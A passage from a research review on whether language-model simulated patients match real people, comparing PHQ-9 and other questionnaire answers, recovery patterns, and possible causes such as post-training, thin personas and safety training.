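
*Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues, February 2026) reported a similar result for 15 personas with alcohol problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro played each persona and scored ten of its states, such as hopelessness and craving, from 1 to 5. Before each reply, it judged what the therapist's last message meant to the patient and updated the scores. Six professionals and three graduate students read 30 first sessions between them and gave an average rating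 of 3.77 out of 5. They gave 4.00 for natural, human-like replies, but 3.47 for whether they could mistake the patient for a real one.

Some of these patients did not cheer up. One persona was supposed to be ready to change but sounded so hopeless that a rater thought it out of character, the opposite of the usual complaint. Another stayed hopeless because the therapist only agreed that things were terrible. Patients could also end a session early, and one rater found it quite natural that they did so with an abusive therapist. The raters objected mainly to the language, which one compared to "a dramatic Disney movie" and another found too clinical.

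*MyMentorLLM* (2026) also found that its simulated patients expressed emotions that fit their disorders. Those with depression expressed mainly sadness and little positive feeling, while those with anxiety expressed more fear. However, a simulated patient can express the right mix of emotions and still recover too soon.

The good ratings and the PSI-Bench results are compatible, partly because the simulators differed. Using sample conversations and a running score for hopelessness may well produce better simulated patients than the frameworks Hoang and colleagues tested. Another reason is that the clinicians judged the plausibility of each patient individually, and nobody rating a dozen transcripts or fewer could see that the mood of hundreds of simulated patients improves on the same schedule.

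The raters in the alcohol study read each patient's persona and private reasoning along with the conversation. This context can make an otherwise odd reply seem sensible, and a therapist doesn't have it with a real patient. Neither study mixed real transcripts with the simulated ones, so we don't know how a real patient would have scored. A severely depressed person who answered mostly in single words might have scored below 4.4 for fluency.

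## Depression questionnaires: too many symptoms and too little variety

Clinicians who rate a simulated patient's transcript have no real patient to compare it with. But tens of thousands of people have answered the standard depression questionnaire, so researchers can compare simulated and real answers item by item.

### The PHQ-9 and its severity bands

People filling in the PHQ-9 (Patient Health Questionnaire) rate how often each of nine problems has bothered them over the past two weeks, choosing from "not at all" (0), "several days" (1), "more than half the days" (2) and "nearly every day" (3). Totals therefore run from 0 to 27. Doctors treat a total of 5 to 9 as mild depression, 10 to 14 as moderate, 15 to 19 as moderately severe, and 20 to 27 as severe. The usual threshold for a diagnosis is 10.

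Two people with the same total score can have quite different symptoms. The table gives invented answers for Ruth, for another student called Omar, and for two students like those that language models tend to produce.

| Problem | Ruth | Omar | First simulated student | Second simulated student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little interest or pleasure | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Low mood | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Sleep | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
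| Tiredness | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Appetite | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Feeling like a failure | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Concentration | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Slowness or restlessness | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Thoughts of death or self-harm | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **15** | **15** | **15** | **15** |

Ruth mainly can't sleep and has lost interest in things, while Omar mainly feels sad and worthless. The differences between their answers on the nine items add up to 8 points, compared with 2 for the two simulated students. There are 27,876 ways to reach a total of 15, so answers can vary a lot even when the total is the same.

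In *Depression is not a consistent syndrome* (2015), Fried and Nesse documented this variety among patients in a large American treatment trial. They argued against relying on total scores in a second paper that year, because individual symptoms differ in their risk factors, course and effect on daily life. *Reading Too Much Into It?* (2026), a study of how language models interpret ambiguous statements, treats loss of interest and low mood as the core symptoms of the PHQ-9 and the other seven as supporting symptoms.

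### Simulated and real people with the same total

*The Average Patient* (2026) is the most thorough comparison of simulated and real answers to depression questionnaires. The researchers asked 17 models to complete the PHQ-9 as a person living with mild, moderate, moderately severe or severe depression. Half of the prompts also warned that questionnaires contain checks for exaggeration. Each model answered each prompt 50 times. The real answers came from 41,714 adults in NHANES, an American national health survey.

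The researchers compared simulated respondents only with real people who had the same total score. This separates the error of producing a wrong total from the error of reaching a believable total through an unlikely combination of symptoms.

The models produced unlikely combinations of symptoms. When total scores were between 15 and 24, the models answered "not at all" to between 0 and 4.5 percent of items, compared with 10 to 15 percent for real people. In the same score range, at least 99 percent of each model's responses included all eight symptoms other than thoughts of death or self-harm, compared with 47 to 60 percent of real people's responses.

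The next table shows the same pattern in each severity band. The figures are medians across the models. The difference between two people is summed over the nine items, as it was for Ruth and Omar.

| Total | Symptoms present: real | Symptoms present: simulated | Difference between two people: real | Difference between two people: simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–9 | 5.1 | 6.6 | 7.6 | 1.1 |
| 10–14 | 6.6 | 8.0 | 8.7 | 1.3 |
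| 15–19 | 7.5 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 1.9 |
| 20–27 | 8.4 | 9.0 | 5.5 | 1.1 |

The first row uses data from only seven models. Each of the other ten produced fewer than 20 total scores between 5 and 9, although the researchers had asked it to simulate mild depression about 100 times.

The researchers repeated the comparison with seven other questionnaires, for conditions such as anxiety, obsessive-compulsive disorder and post-traumatic stress, using eight human samples in all. Real people varied 1.5 to 11 times as much as simulated patients with the same totals. The gap was smallest on a post-traumatic stress questionnaire and largest on the PHQ-9.

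The simulated patients reported too many symptoms on some questionnaires, but not all. On one about physical complaints, only 21 percent of them reported fainting spells, compared with 76 percent of real people with the same total scores. The models seem to include the symptoms that people associate with a condition and leave out the unexpected ones.

Most people in a national health survey are not patients, and people in treatment for depression may have more of the nine symptoms, so the researchers also checked 2,359 older adults in rural China who were entering a depression trial. These patients had all nine symptoms even less often than Americans with the same total scores, 2.5 percent of the time compared with 5 percent.

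A better objection is that the persona was a single sentence describing nobody in particular, so it gave the model no details that would make 50 sets of answers vary as those of 50 people would. This weakens the finding about variety, although the researchers also tried longer personas, which narrowed the gap without closing it. It weakens the finding about symptoms less, because real people with totals from 15 to 19 lack one or two of the nine symptoms, and a single typical patient should too.

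None of the 17 models was among the strongest available in late 2026. Within the families tested, larger models did not reliably produce more variety.

### The average-patient hypothesis

The researchers' explanation, which they call the average-patient hypothesis, is that a model gives every item the usual answer for someone with that condition at that severity. All nine PHQ-9 items are well-known symptoms of depression, so in the simplest version every item gets the same score: 1 for mild depression, 2 for moderate and 3 for severe. The predicted total is nine times that score.

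| Severity in the persona | PHQ-9 band | Predicted total | Median simulated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 5–9 | 9 | 12 |
| Moderate | 10–14 | 18 | 17 |
| Moderately severe | 15–19 | none | 21 |
| Severe | 20–27 | 27 | 25 |

The hypothesis predicts a score of 18 for a person described as moderately depressed, which is well above the moderate band. The observed median was 17. The prediction is also close for severe depression, but it is too low for mild depression because the models gave some items a 2.

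For ten of the models, researchers can see the probability of each possible answer. When the researchers asked these models one item at a time, the most likely answer matched the predicted level for 63 to 85 percent of items. For real people with the same totals, the figure was 48 to 56 percent. The simplest version of the hypothesis is therefore fairly accurate but not exact.

A model that gives the typical answer to every questionnaire item can simulate an atypical patient. Suppose that each of eight symptoms affects 80 percent of patients, independently of the others. The model would then simulate a patient with all eight symptoms, but only about 17 percent of real patients (0.8⁸) would have them all.

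The hypothesis also predicts that answers will hardly vary. If a model gives the typical answer to each item at least 95 percent of the time, at least 55 percent of its totals will match the predicted total exactly, and two totals for the same persona will differ by at most 2.7 points on average.

### Whether "mild depression" is a diagnosis

The high totals may be correct. A doctor who says someone has mild depression may be diagnosing them, and people with a diagnosis usually score 10 or more. If so, 12 is a sensible total for someone with mild depression, and the researchers were wrong to expect 5 to 9.

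To test whether the depression label explained the high totals, the researchers told two models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, only how the past two weeks had affected the person's daily life, without mentioning depression or any symptom. The description meant to match mild depression still produced median totals of 12 and 13, with 98 and 94 percent of responses above the mild band, so the label alone doesn't explain the high totals. However, the researchers wrote the descriptions themselves, and no human readers filled in the questionnaire from them, so it's hard to know what total such a person should have.

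The diagnostic reading also explains the results for moderate depression less well, because totals from 10 to 14 already reach the threshold and the models still gave higher totals. More importantly, it addresses only how high the totals are, and the simulated patients would have too many symptoms for their totals even if every total were right.

### The information budget

A model can produce varied patients only if something makes the answers differ. *The Average Patient* expresses this as an information budget:

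$$H(\text{answers}) \le I(\text{persona};\text{answers}) + \sum_{k=1}^{9} H(\text{answer}_k \mid \text{persona})$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of variety in bits, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options. The left side is the variety in a whole set of simulated questionnaires. On the right, $I$ is the information that gets from the personas into the answers, and the sum adds up the randomness left in each answer once the persona is fixed.

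Both parts are small when the persona is one sentence. Naming one of four severities supplies at most 2 bits. Each answer has four options, so it could add up to 2 more. The models' answers averaged only 0.29 to 0.73 bits each, compared with 1.15 to 1.51 for real people with the same totals. Over nine items, a model has room for the equivalent of 6 to 97 equally likely sets of answers to one persona, compared with about 1,300 to 12,500 for those real people. These are rough estimates, each from 50 questionnaires.

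The formula suggests that answers would vary more if the persona contained more information or the answers were more random. The researchers tested randomness by moving simulated answers up or down a level until they varied as much as real ones, but this disrupted the relationships between symptoms. Among real people with the same total score, those who sleep badly also tend to be tired, and those who can't concentrate tend to have less trouble with low mood. The models reproduced these patterns only weakly.

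On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the national pattern, real samples of the same size scored 0.53 to 0.77, the models 0.13 to 0.61, and the models with added randomness 0.01 to 0.12. More randomness caused a similar problem for Bang and colleagues' survey respondents, making them contradict themselves.

### People who pretend to be ill

Psychologists who study faked illness also have healthy people pretend to have a disorder, and compare their answers with those of people who have it. *The Average Patient* uses data from one such study, by Boskovic and Giromini, in which university students completed a 20-item checklist of post-traumatic symptoms rather than the PHQ-9. Of the students, 69 had suffered a physical or psychological injury, and 46 were uninjured and said so. Another 39 were uninjured but pretended to be injured, in a scenario where an injury would earn them a tuition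 deduction and nobody would find out they were lying.

The pretenders answered "not at all" 0.90 times as often as injured students with the same totals, but the margin of error (0.75 to 1.03) includes 1, which would mean no difference. When the 17 models played an injured student, none answered "not at all" more than 0.37 times as often as injured students with the same totals. A second analysis, which adjusted for the particular items, found that the pretenders used "not at all" a little too rarely, but every model was further off.

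People may be better at this because they invent one particular patient and give that patient some of their own sound sleep or good appetite. The study didn't test that explanation.

The comparison is limited because few injured students had totals as high as the models', so each model was compared with only 14 to 24 different students. People with such high totals also rarely answer "not at all", which leaves little room for a difference. Measured in percentage points instead of ratios, only one model's shortfall was significantly larger than the pretenders'.

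The researchers also asked the models to play the student who was faking. Human pretenders scored no higher than injured students, but 15 of the 17 models both scored higher and answered "extremely" more often in the faking role than in the injured one. GPT-5-mini's total rose by 28.6 points on a scale with a maximum of 80.

### Too ill rather than too cheerful

In *The Average Patient*, between 60 and 100 percent of simulated patients with totals from 15 to 24 reported thoughts of death or self-harm, depending on the model, compared with 43 percent of real people in that range. A model that made everyone too positive would instead produce depressed patients with low totals, many "not at all" answers and especially few reports of such thoughts.

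Sameness explains these results better. Every well-known symptom fits a persona that includes the word "depression", so the model includes them all, which raises the total score. Of the three tendencies, this is a fault of coherence rather than positivity. It is also compatible with the quick recoveries in PSI-Bench, since a patient can start out too ill and then improve too fast. PSI-Bench's simulated patients did start out more negative than the human ones.

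Stronger evidence against positivity comes from personas that were not described as depressed. In *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, Keough (2026) gave four inexpensive models 120 personas that combined race, gender identity, income and relationship status. The prompt asked for the symptoms statistically likely for each persona. The models answered the PHQ-8, which omits the PHQ-9's item on death and self-harm and is scored from 0 to 24. Keough compared half of the 28,800 responses with NHANES averages, leaving out transgender personas because no suitable national data exist for them.

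The simulated averages were 2.8 to 5.5 points too high in every group that Keough could check, and 18 percent of simulated people scored 10 or more, compared with 7.5 percent of real adults. Part of the excess arises because the simulated people were compared with real people in different circumstances. The low-income personas had the largest excess, 5.5 points, but they also mentioned being on Medicaid, the public insurance programme, and allowing for that lowers the excess to 4.2. The prompt also resembled a clinic visit, where people score higher than the general public. About half of the excess remained when the simulated people were compared with ordinary primary-care patients.

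But none of Keough's 14,400 simulated people had a severe score of 20 or more, compared with about 0.6 percent of real adults. More than half of the simulated people scored between 5 and 9, while only 15 percent of real adults do and most score 4 or less. Positivity might explain the lack of severe cases, but it can't explain why so few simulated people were well.

A habit of avoiding the ends of the scale would explain both results, and Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found it in simulated employees. Keough's data can't distinguish this habit from a fixed idea of what a patient looks like. The PHQ-9 results suggest that the habit doesn't fully explain the scores, because a person needs at least seven answers of "nearly every day" to reach 25, the median for severe depression.

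The request may also have excluded severe cases, because nothing in a request for likely symptoms would lead a model to produce an unusually ill person. Keough accepts a similar point about variety and says that the design can't show whether simulated people vary too little. An earlier version of the paper claimed that they do, but Keough withdrew the claim.

### Convincing patients in an unconvincing population

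Each of Keough's simulated patients could look convincing individually. Doctors diagnose depression only if a person has low mood or loss of interest, so a high total score without either would be suspicious. Among simulated patients with totals of 10 or more, 97.3 percent scored at least 2 on one of these two items. The check is lenient, because about 90 percent would have passed if the answers had been independent, but three of the four models clearly did better than chance.

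Keough also compared pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the two fell in different severity bands about a third of the time. This is compatible with the finding that simulated patients are too alike, because the two totals differed by less than 2 points on average. Many totals were close to 10, where a small change moves a score from mild to moderate depression.

The simulation also got differences between groups wrong, exaggerating some and missing others. The real gap in average scores between people on low and high incomes is 2.0 points, but the simulated gap was 4.75. Black Americans score 0.33 points higher than white Americans on average, but this small gap disappeared in the simulation. Ratto found a similar mixture of exaggerated and missing differences in ordinary surveys, so a stereotype about one group does not reliably predict how a model will simulate another.

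Two other studies looked at individual items. In *The reliability illusion in synthetic patients*, Shen and Han (2026) gave four open models personas with different severities of depression and anxiety. *The Average Patient* reports that the models' answers were highly consistent, but that most PHQ-9 items worked differently for simulated people than for real ones, meaning that a simulated and a real person with the same overall level of depression would tend to answer those items differently. *Auditing Item Fairness With AI-Simulated Personas*, a conference paper, found that items on another depression scale, the CES-D, worked differently for simulated men and women, but these differences didn't match those between real men and women.

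### Moderate eating disorders

Eating disorders provide a useful check because the personas in the main study simulating them described particular patients. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) took five published case descriptions of women with eating disorders and removed their questionnaire scores. Six models then played each woman 50 times and completed the same questionnaire, which is scored from 0 to 6.

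The women's real scores ranged from 2.64 to 5.25, but the simulated scores, averaged over the six models, ranged only from 4.92 to 5.48. Every model was within 0.43 points of the real score for the most severe case but overstated the mildest by 1.4 to 2.7 points. Haase and colleagues call this the "missing middle". A researcher who tested only severe cases would conclude that the simulation worked.

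The models used some details from the case descriptions. A woman who binged without dieting scored much lower on dietary restraint than one with strict food rules. But all five women scored close to the maximum for unhappiness with their shape and weight. Overall scores were nearly the same whether the models were given full case histories or just a diagnosis and a few facts, such as age, weight and how often the woman binged. The models apparently based the women's feelings on a general idea of eating disorders.

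The models wrongly made different women answer alike. They also gave almost identical answers each time they played the same woman, but this is not an error in itself, because a real patient who answers twice should also be fairly consistent. The study is small, with one published score for each woman and no human actors playing the same cases. Four of the models also played a healthy woman and gave her scores close to zero, so they don't simply endorse every symptom on the questionnaire.

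Haase and colleagues also interviewed the simulated patients over nine exchanges. With four of the five models tested, the patients became slightly more ill as they talked, and their scores rose by 0.08 to 0.22 points. The interviewer followed a script, asked simple questions and gave no opinions or advice. The PSI-Bench patients who improved within a few turns were talking to a therapist played by a language model. The two studies covered different disorders and measured different things, but the contrast suggests that simulated patients recover quickly partly because somebody is trying to help them.

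## Whether post-training is the cause

The researcher who had GPT-4o complete the Academic Motivation Scale suggested that the model tends to produce positive, coherent and goal-directed output. An experiment on one finished model can't show where such a tendency comes from. Post-training is the obvious suspect, but blaming it for poor portrayals of Ruth, Callum and Denise requires four claims to be true:

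- Post-training favours answers that people approve of.
- It narrows or shifts what the model produces.
- The change carries over when the model plays a persona.
- Unmotivated, torn or depressed behaviour is part of what the model lost.

Most of the evidence on these claims concerns money and opinions rather than mood.

### What post-training favours

Developers usually begin post-training by having the base model imitate example answers. They then collect people's preferences between pairs of answers and adjust the model to produce the preferred kind, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. In theory, this adjustment changes the probability of an answer $x$ from $\pi_0(x)$ to

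$$\pi^*(x) \propto \pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

where $r(x)$ is the reward for the answer, and a larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to its starting point.

Suppose a model playing students answers a question about college with "no idea why I'm here" 20 percent of the time and gives a keener answer the rest of the time. If the keener answers score one point higher and $\beta$ is 0.5, their odds rise by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4, and the unmotivated answer falls to about 3 percent. The model can still produce the unmotivated answer, but only about 16 of 500 simulated students would give it, down from 100.

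The calculation assumes that raters prefer the keener answer. If the user had asked for a bored student, raters might prefer the bored answer because it follows the request. Training on those preferences would make Callum easier to simulate.

Preferences may also matter less than the example answers. *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (2024) tested a Llama 2 model across both steps. Its agreeableness score rose by 22.9 points after training on the examples, and by only 0.6 after preference training. The examples leaned heavily towards agreeable behaviour, while the preference data was almost balanced. The model is old and small, but the result suggests that an assistant can become agreeable by copying agreeable text, without anyone rewarding it for agreeableness. Developers still choose the examples, so a looser version of the claim about approval still holds.

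### Predicting what people do

In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) compared 120 pairs of models, each a base model and a post-trained version from the same developer. They gave each model the record of a game up to the point where a real person had to choose, and measured the probability the model assigned to each option. In each pair, the model whose probabilities correlated more closely with people's choices counted as better. The main test covered 10,050 human decisions in four kinds of repeated game.

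In the bargaining game, players take turns proposing how to split a sum of money. In the persuasion game, a buyer decides 20 times whether to buy a product based on what a seller says about it. In the negotiation game, players negotiate a price. The repeated matrix games are ten-round versions of classic problems such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player chooses whether to cooperate. Shapira and colleagues excluded pairs of models if neither predicted well, or if either put less than 80 percent of its probability, on average, on the permitted answers. The last two rows of the table come from separate sets of human choices, each made once and without any history.

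| Decisions predicted | Pairs won by the base model | Pairs won by the post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot matrix games | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Base models won the repeated games by 213 to 22. Prompt format doesn't explain this, because they still won by about five to one when both models received plain text, and again when both received the chat format that only the post-trained model had seen in training.

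The post-trained models predicted people's choices better than the base models in one-shot games and lotteries. In the bargaining game, they did better in the first round, by 61 pairs to 32, but worse in the later rounds, by 82 to 4. Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training moves a model's predictions towards what people ought to do. In a single game people behave roughly as game theory recommends, but after a few rounds they bluff, bear grudges and retaliate. The one-shot games support this reading, since the post-trained models' predictions there had an average correlation of 0.41 with the game-theoretic solution, compared with 0.28 for the base models' predictions and 0.62 for human choices.

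A counselling session is also a repeated interaction, because Ruth's tenth message depends on the nine before it. PSI-Bench's simulated patients likewise began at much the same stage as the human patients and moved ahead of them within a few turns. The resemblance is suggestive, but accepting or rejecting an offer of money is much simpler than writing a depressed student's reply. The human players were also playing against language models, so their choices may not be typical of how people treat one another.

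Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, found a more mixed effect. Their benchmark combines 20 sets of human data, from opinion surveys to moral dilemmas, and asks models to predict how a group's answers divide among the options. If $P$ is the real distribution, $Q$ the prediction and $U$ an even split, the score is essentially

$$S = 100\left(1-\frac{\text{distance between } P \text{ and } Q}{\text{distance between } P \text{ and } U}\right)$$

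A perfect prediction scores 100, and guessing an even split scores 0. The best of the 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8.

Hu and colleagues then compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned (post-trained) versions. They rated each question by how much people disagreed, from 0 (everyone gives the same answer) to 1 (answers divide evenly). Instruction tuning improved the score by up to 40 points where people mostly agreed. The improvement shrank steadily as disagreement grew and reached zero at about 0.8. Above that, instruction tuning lowered the score.

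A further analysis separated two effects behind this pattern. Post-training directly added 6.46 points, probably because the models followed the instructions better, and subtracted 1.74 points by narrowing their answers, so it helped on average. Part of the gain may come from the method, since Hu and colleagues read probabilities directly from the base models but asked the post-trained models to write out percentages. They used the method that suited each kind of model best, but as a result the models compared differ in both their training and how their answers were collected.

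Neither Shapira and colleagues nor Hu and colleagues measured mood or motivation. The closest test in SimBench is a Big Five questionnaire, which has an overall score but no separate one for neuroticism. Among real people with the same PHQ-9 total, answers to an item have 1.15 to 1.51 bits of entropy out of a possible 2, which is roughly 0.58 to 0.76 on SimBench's disagreement scale. That is just below the point where instruction tuning stops helping. If depression items followed SimBench's trend, post-training would make little difference to them overall, but the trend comes from whole populations answering other kinds of question.

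In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested models on a much larger collection of data, consisting of transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants. The base model predicted individual responses better than its post-trained version in almost every comparison. The average effect of instruction tuning was small, at 0.11 standard deviations, but in Alibaba's Qwen family it grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

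The post-trained models in this study also picked the most common human response less often. A model that had only become too certain would still pick it as often as before, so post-training must have shifted which response the models favoured as well as narrowing their range. Other training can have the opposite effect. Binz and colleagues found that extra training on people's choices in experiments improved the predictions of one model, Centaur, on new tasks by 0.28 standard deviations.

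Post-training does not harm models' factual knowledge of populations. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether models know how characteristics are distributed in real populations. In every model family, the post-trained version did as well as its base model or better, though no model did well.

Differences in the prompts help explain the conflicting results. The repeated games and the experiment transcripts include a particular person's earlier choices, while SimBench and the one-shot games don't. Base models seem to have an advantage when they can continue a record of someone's behaviour, which is what their training prepares them for. The usual test of simulated depression, a questionnaire answered from a one-line persona, contains no such record, so this evidence gives little reason to expect a base model to do much better on it.

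### Whether personas inherit the change

The shift in the assistant's behaviour wouldn't matter if a persona could override post-training. Shapira and colleagues tested this by adding a role to the prompt in the bargaining and negotiation games. With no role, base models won 101 pairs and lost 5. They won 102 and lost 4 when both models had an "emotional" persona, and won 100 and lost 6 when both had a "selfish" one. So telling a post-trained model to be emotional did not close the gap. The test is of limited relevance to Ruth, because an emotional bargainer might be furious or impulsive rather than depressed.

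Binz and colleagues gave models facts about the actual participants, including age, education and, where available, clinical diagnoses and questionnaire results. This had almost no effect on predictions, between −0.02 and 0.02 standard deviations, and almost none for base models either. If a persona also fails in a base model, post-training can't be the reason it fails.

Base models also struggle with personas. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) found that post-trained models produced assigned personality profiles much more reliably than base models. The post-trained Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters did better than the base version with 70 billion. Base models also depend heavily on the layout of a prompt. When Shapira and colleagues replaced their structured format with looser wording, the total probability that base models gave to the permitted answers fell from about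 90 percent to below 10. A base model might therefore be able to simulate a person with low mood or motivation well, but still be hard to prompt into doing it.

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, found that what post-trained models report about themselves often doesn't match what they do. Giving the models an agreeable persona strongly raised their agreeableness scores on a questionnaire. It had almost no effect on how readily they changed their answer to a moral dilemma after seeing that a user disagreed, although agreeable people should give way more often. If the same holds for amotivation, a simulated Callum could report on a questionnaire that he doesn't care and then work diligently through whatever task he was given. Han and colleagues ran this test only on post-trained models, so a base model might show the same mismatch.

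### Mood before and after post-training

The same study comes closest to directly testing the three tendencies. Han and colleagues gave six small base models and their post-trained versions a Big Five questionnaire and another on self-regulation, which covers self-control and the pursuit of goals. The post-trained models scored lower on neuroticism and higher on agreeableness, openness and self-regulation. When the researchers repeated the questions, the post-trained models' answers also varied 40 percent less on the Big Five and 45 percent less on self-regulation. Their answers were therefore more positive, consistent and goal-directed, as the argument about post-training predicts.

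There are several reasons for caution. The models answered without a persona, and Meyer and colleagues showed that much of a model's score in that situation can come from a preference for one end of the scale. Han and colleagues compared the links between traits with those found in human studies, but they didn't compare the scores themselves with people's. The base models may therefore have scored too high in neuroticism, rather than the post-trained models too low. They also describe the post-trained models as about one standard deviation lower in neuroticism, but that number is a coefficient from a regression that predicts which kind of model gave the answers. It supports the direction of the difference but doesn't measure its size.

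A direct test would give a base model and its post-trained version the same personas and depression or motivation questionnaire, then compare both models' answers with those of real people. *The Average Patient* leaves the role of training to future work, and nobody appears to have published such a comparison. The OLMo models would suit this test because their developers make the whole training process public, so researchers could see at which step the answers changed.

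*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) examines a model's internal activity rather than its questionnaire answers. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, and recorded its internal activity to find a characteristic pattern for each emotion. They then measured these patterns just before the assistant's reply to various prompts, in both the base model and the post-trained one.

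Post-training strengthened the patterns for "brooding", "gloomy", "vulnerable" and "sad", and weakened those for "playful", "exuberant" and "enthusiastic". The shift was almost the same for neutral and upsetting prompts. When a user praised the model extravagantly, the base model began its reply by saying it was flattered, while the post-trained model said that such praise was uncomfortable. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that training discouraged both gushing and hostility. They also stress that these patterns represent concepts of emotions and don't imply that the model feels anything.

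This counts against the idea that post-training simply makes models cheerful. But the measurement covers only the assistant's own turn in one model, and a gloomier assistant wouldn't necessarily play a gloomier patient. The patterns for "spiteful" and "obstinate" also weakened. If that change carried over to personas, it would weaken portrayals of clients who resist a counsellor more than portrayals of clients who are merely sad.

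The direction of post-training's effect also varies between developers. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) studied how models express distress when a user keeps rejecting their answers. To compare base and post-trained models fairly, they supplied the beginning of a reply and had a judge model score the frustration in the continuation. The base versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo behaved similarly, but post-training raised frustration in Google's Gemma and lowered it in the other two. When the supplied beginning was neutral, post-trained Gemma produced high frustration in 6 percent of continuations, compared with 2 percent for base Gemma and none for post-trained Qwen and OLMo.

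Soligo and colleagues also removed most of Gemma's distress with very little training. Using 280 pairs of calm and frustrated replies, they cut the share of highly frustrated responses from 35 percent to 0.3 percent. These results concern an assistant failing at puzzles rather than portraying somebody else, but they show that the emotional effect of post-training depends on the examples a developer chooses. *Eeyore* (2025) used the same kinds of training to make a model play depressed clients.

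None of this suggests that post-training deletes low mood. The preference formula lowers an answer's probability but never to zero, and post-trained models readily produce symptoms of depression, giving simulated patients too many. Shapira and colleagues make a similar point about their games, where post-trained models won some contests and lost others, which general damage to the models' knowledge wouldn't explain. The evidence that post-training makes simulated people too alike is therefore better than the evidence that it makes them too happy. The only evidence on Callum's lack of reasons and Denise's conflicting wishes is indirect, such as the higher self-regulation scores.

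### Personas with too little information

The cause may instead be the way the persona is written. A prompt that describes someone only as "moderately depressed" leaves out whether the person sleeps badly or feels worthless, and better training could not recover that information. Several results support this explanation. Sabour and colleagues trace over-cooperative clients to profiles that describe a problem but not its cause. Hoang and colleagues found that the choice of simulation framework could matter more than the capability of the model. In *The Average Patient*, showing the model five real people's completed questionnaires brought the answers closer to human ones than adding an invented biography did.

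But a short persona doesn't explain why a model gives nearly the same answers every time it is given that persona. A persona that specifies only moderate depression leaves open how the person sleeps, so over many attempts a good predictor's answers would vary about as much as those of moderately depressed people.

Giving a base model and its post-trained version the same one-line persona would show whether the short persona or post-training makes the answers uniform. If both models gave uniform answers, and both gave more varied ones with a fuller profile, post-training would not be the cause. If the base model's answers already varied as much as real people's, the one-line persona would be sufficient, and post-training would have removed the variety. The base model's answers would also need to correlate with each other as real people's do, because random answers can vary just as much.

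### People who leave little text behind

Language models learn about people from what people write, and a student who sees no point in studying is unlikely to write an essay about it. Withdrawn people post less, answer fewer surveys and leave conversations early. Much of the writing about apathy comes from novelists, psychologists and people who have recovered, who had the energy to describe it well. A model trained on such text would learn to portray apathy as articulate, with causes and a turning point, before any post-training began.

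Some positivity may start before post-training. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026) asked models to rate how it would feel to win or lose various sums, on a scale from −50 to 50. People given the same task rate gains and losses about equally. Eight of the nine post-trained models rated gains more strongly than losses of the same size, and so did the only base model tested, Llama 3.1 405B. Marks and Vollberg call the base-model result preliminary, and it held for only 62 percent of that model's simulated participants. The difference between gains and losses also largely disappeared in the two post-trained models that rated many sums together.

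Depressed people write a great deal online, and so do people who can't decide whether to leave a job or a marriage, but amotivated people write little about their amotivation. If this difference in training text is the cause, a base model should portray Ruth and Denise reasonably well and Callum badly. It would portray all three well if post-training were the whole cause. A second test would be to add transcripts of bored, unwilling students to the base model's training text, which should improve its portrayal of Callum without any change to post-training.

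### Training to answer rather than to be answered

Post-training teaches language models to play the assistant, who responds, explains and keeps going, while the user brings the problem, loses interest and leaves. A simulated client has to play the user's part. This would explain why GPT-4o, when playing the user in Naous and colleagues' tests, tended to answer questions instead of asking them and rarely ended a conversation. It would also explain why some simulated clients start proposing solutions to their own problems.

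Training on the assistant's messages is part of post-training, but the harm would come from the role the model practises, not from raters' approval. Changing what raters reward therefore wouldn't help if the model still practised only the assistant's part. To separate the two causes, a researcher could train two copies of one base model on the same conversations, one on the assistant's messages and the other on the user's, with no preference training. If the role is the cause, only the copy trained on the assistant's messages should struggle to be brief, stay confused or leave the conversation. Naous and colleagues trained a user model, which is close to half of this experiment, but they compared it with finished assistants, which differed from it in more than the role they had practised.

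Post-training is a much weaker explanation for the questionnaire results. Assistants are trained to answer questions, yet simulated patients are most uniform on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire.

### Safety rules and villains

Developers train models to avoid certain content, some of which resembles what a depressed person might say. A model that has learned to respond to despair with encouragement and a helpline number might soften Ruth's despair even though she is fictional.

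The best evidence that such rules affect acting comes from models playing villains. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, had leading models play 800 characters from fiction, 200 at each of four moral levels. A judge model scored each performance by starting from 5 points and deducting some for each out-of-character line or action, with a small bonus for longer parts. The average score was 3.21 for moral paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good people, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Among the villains' traits, hypocrisy, deceit and selfishness drew the largest deductions. Models often had villains shout instead of scheme. In one scene, Claude Opus 4.1 turned a subtle contest between two manipulative rulers into insults and threats.

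Yi and colleagues attribute this to safety training, but they tested only post-trained models, and a base model might do just as badly because deceit is hard to write. Their figures for individual traits also don't fit the explanation well. The average deduction for loyalty in the most virtuous characters was 3.43, slightly more than the 3.33 for cruelty in villains. Scores fell most between flawed but good characters and egoists, who are selfish but not dangerous. That looks more like a general preference for nice people than the effect of a rule against harmful content.

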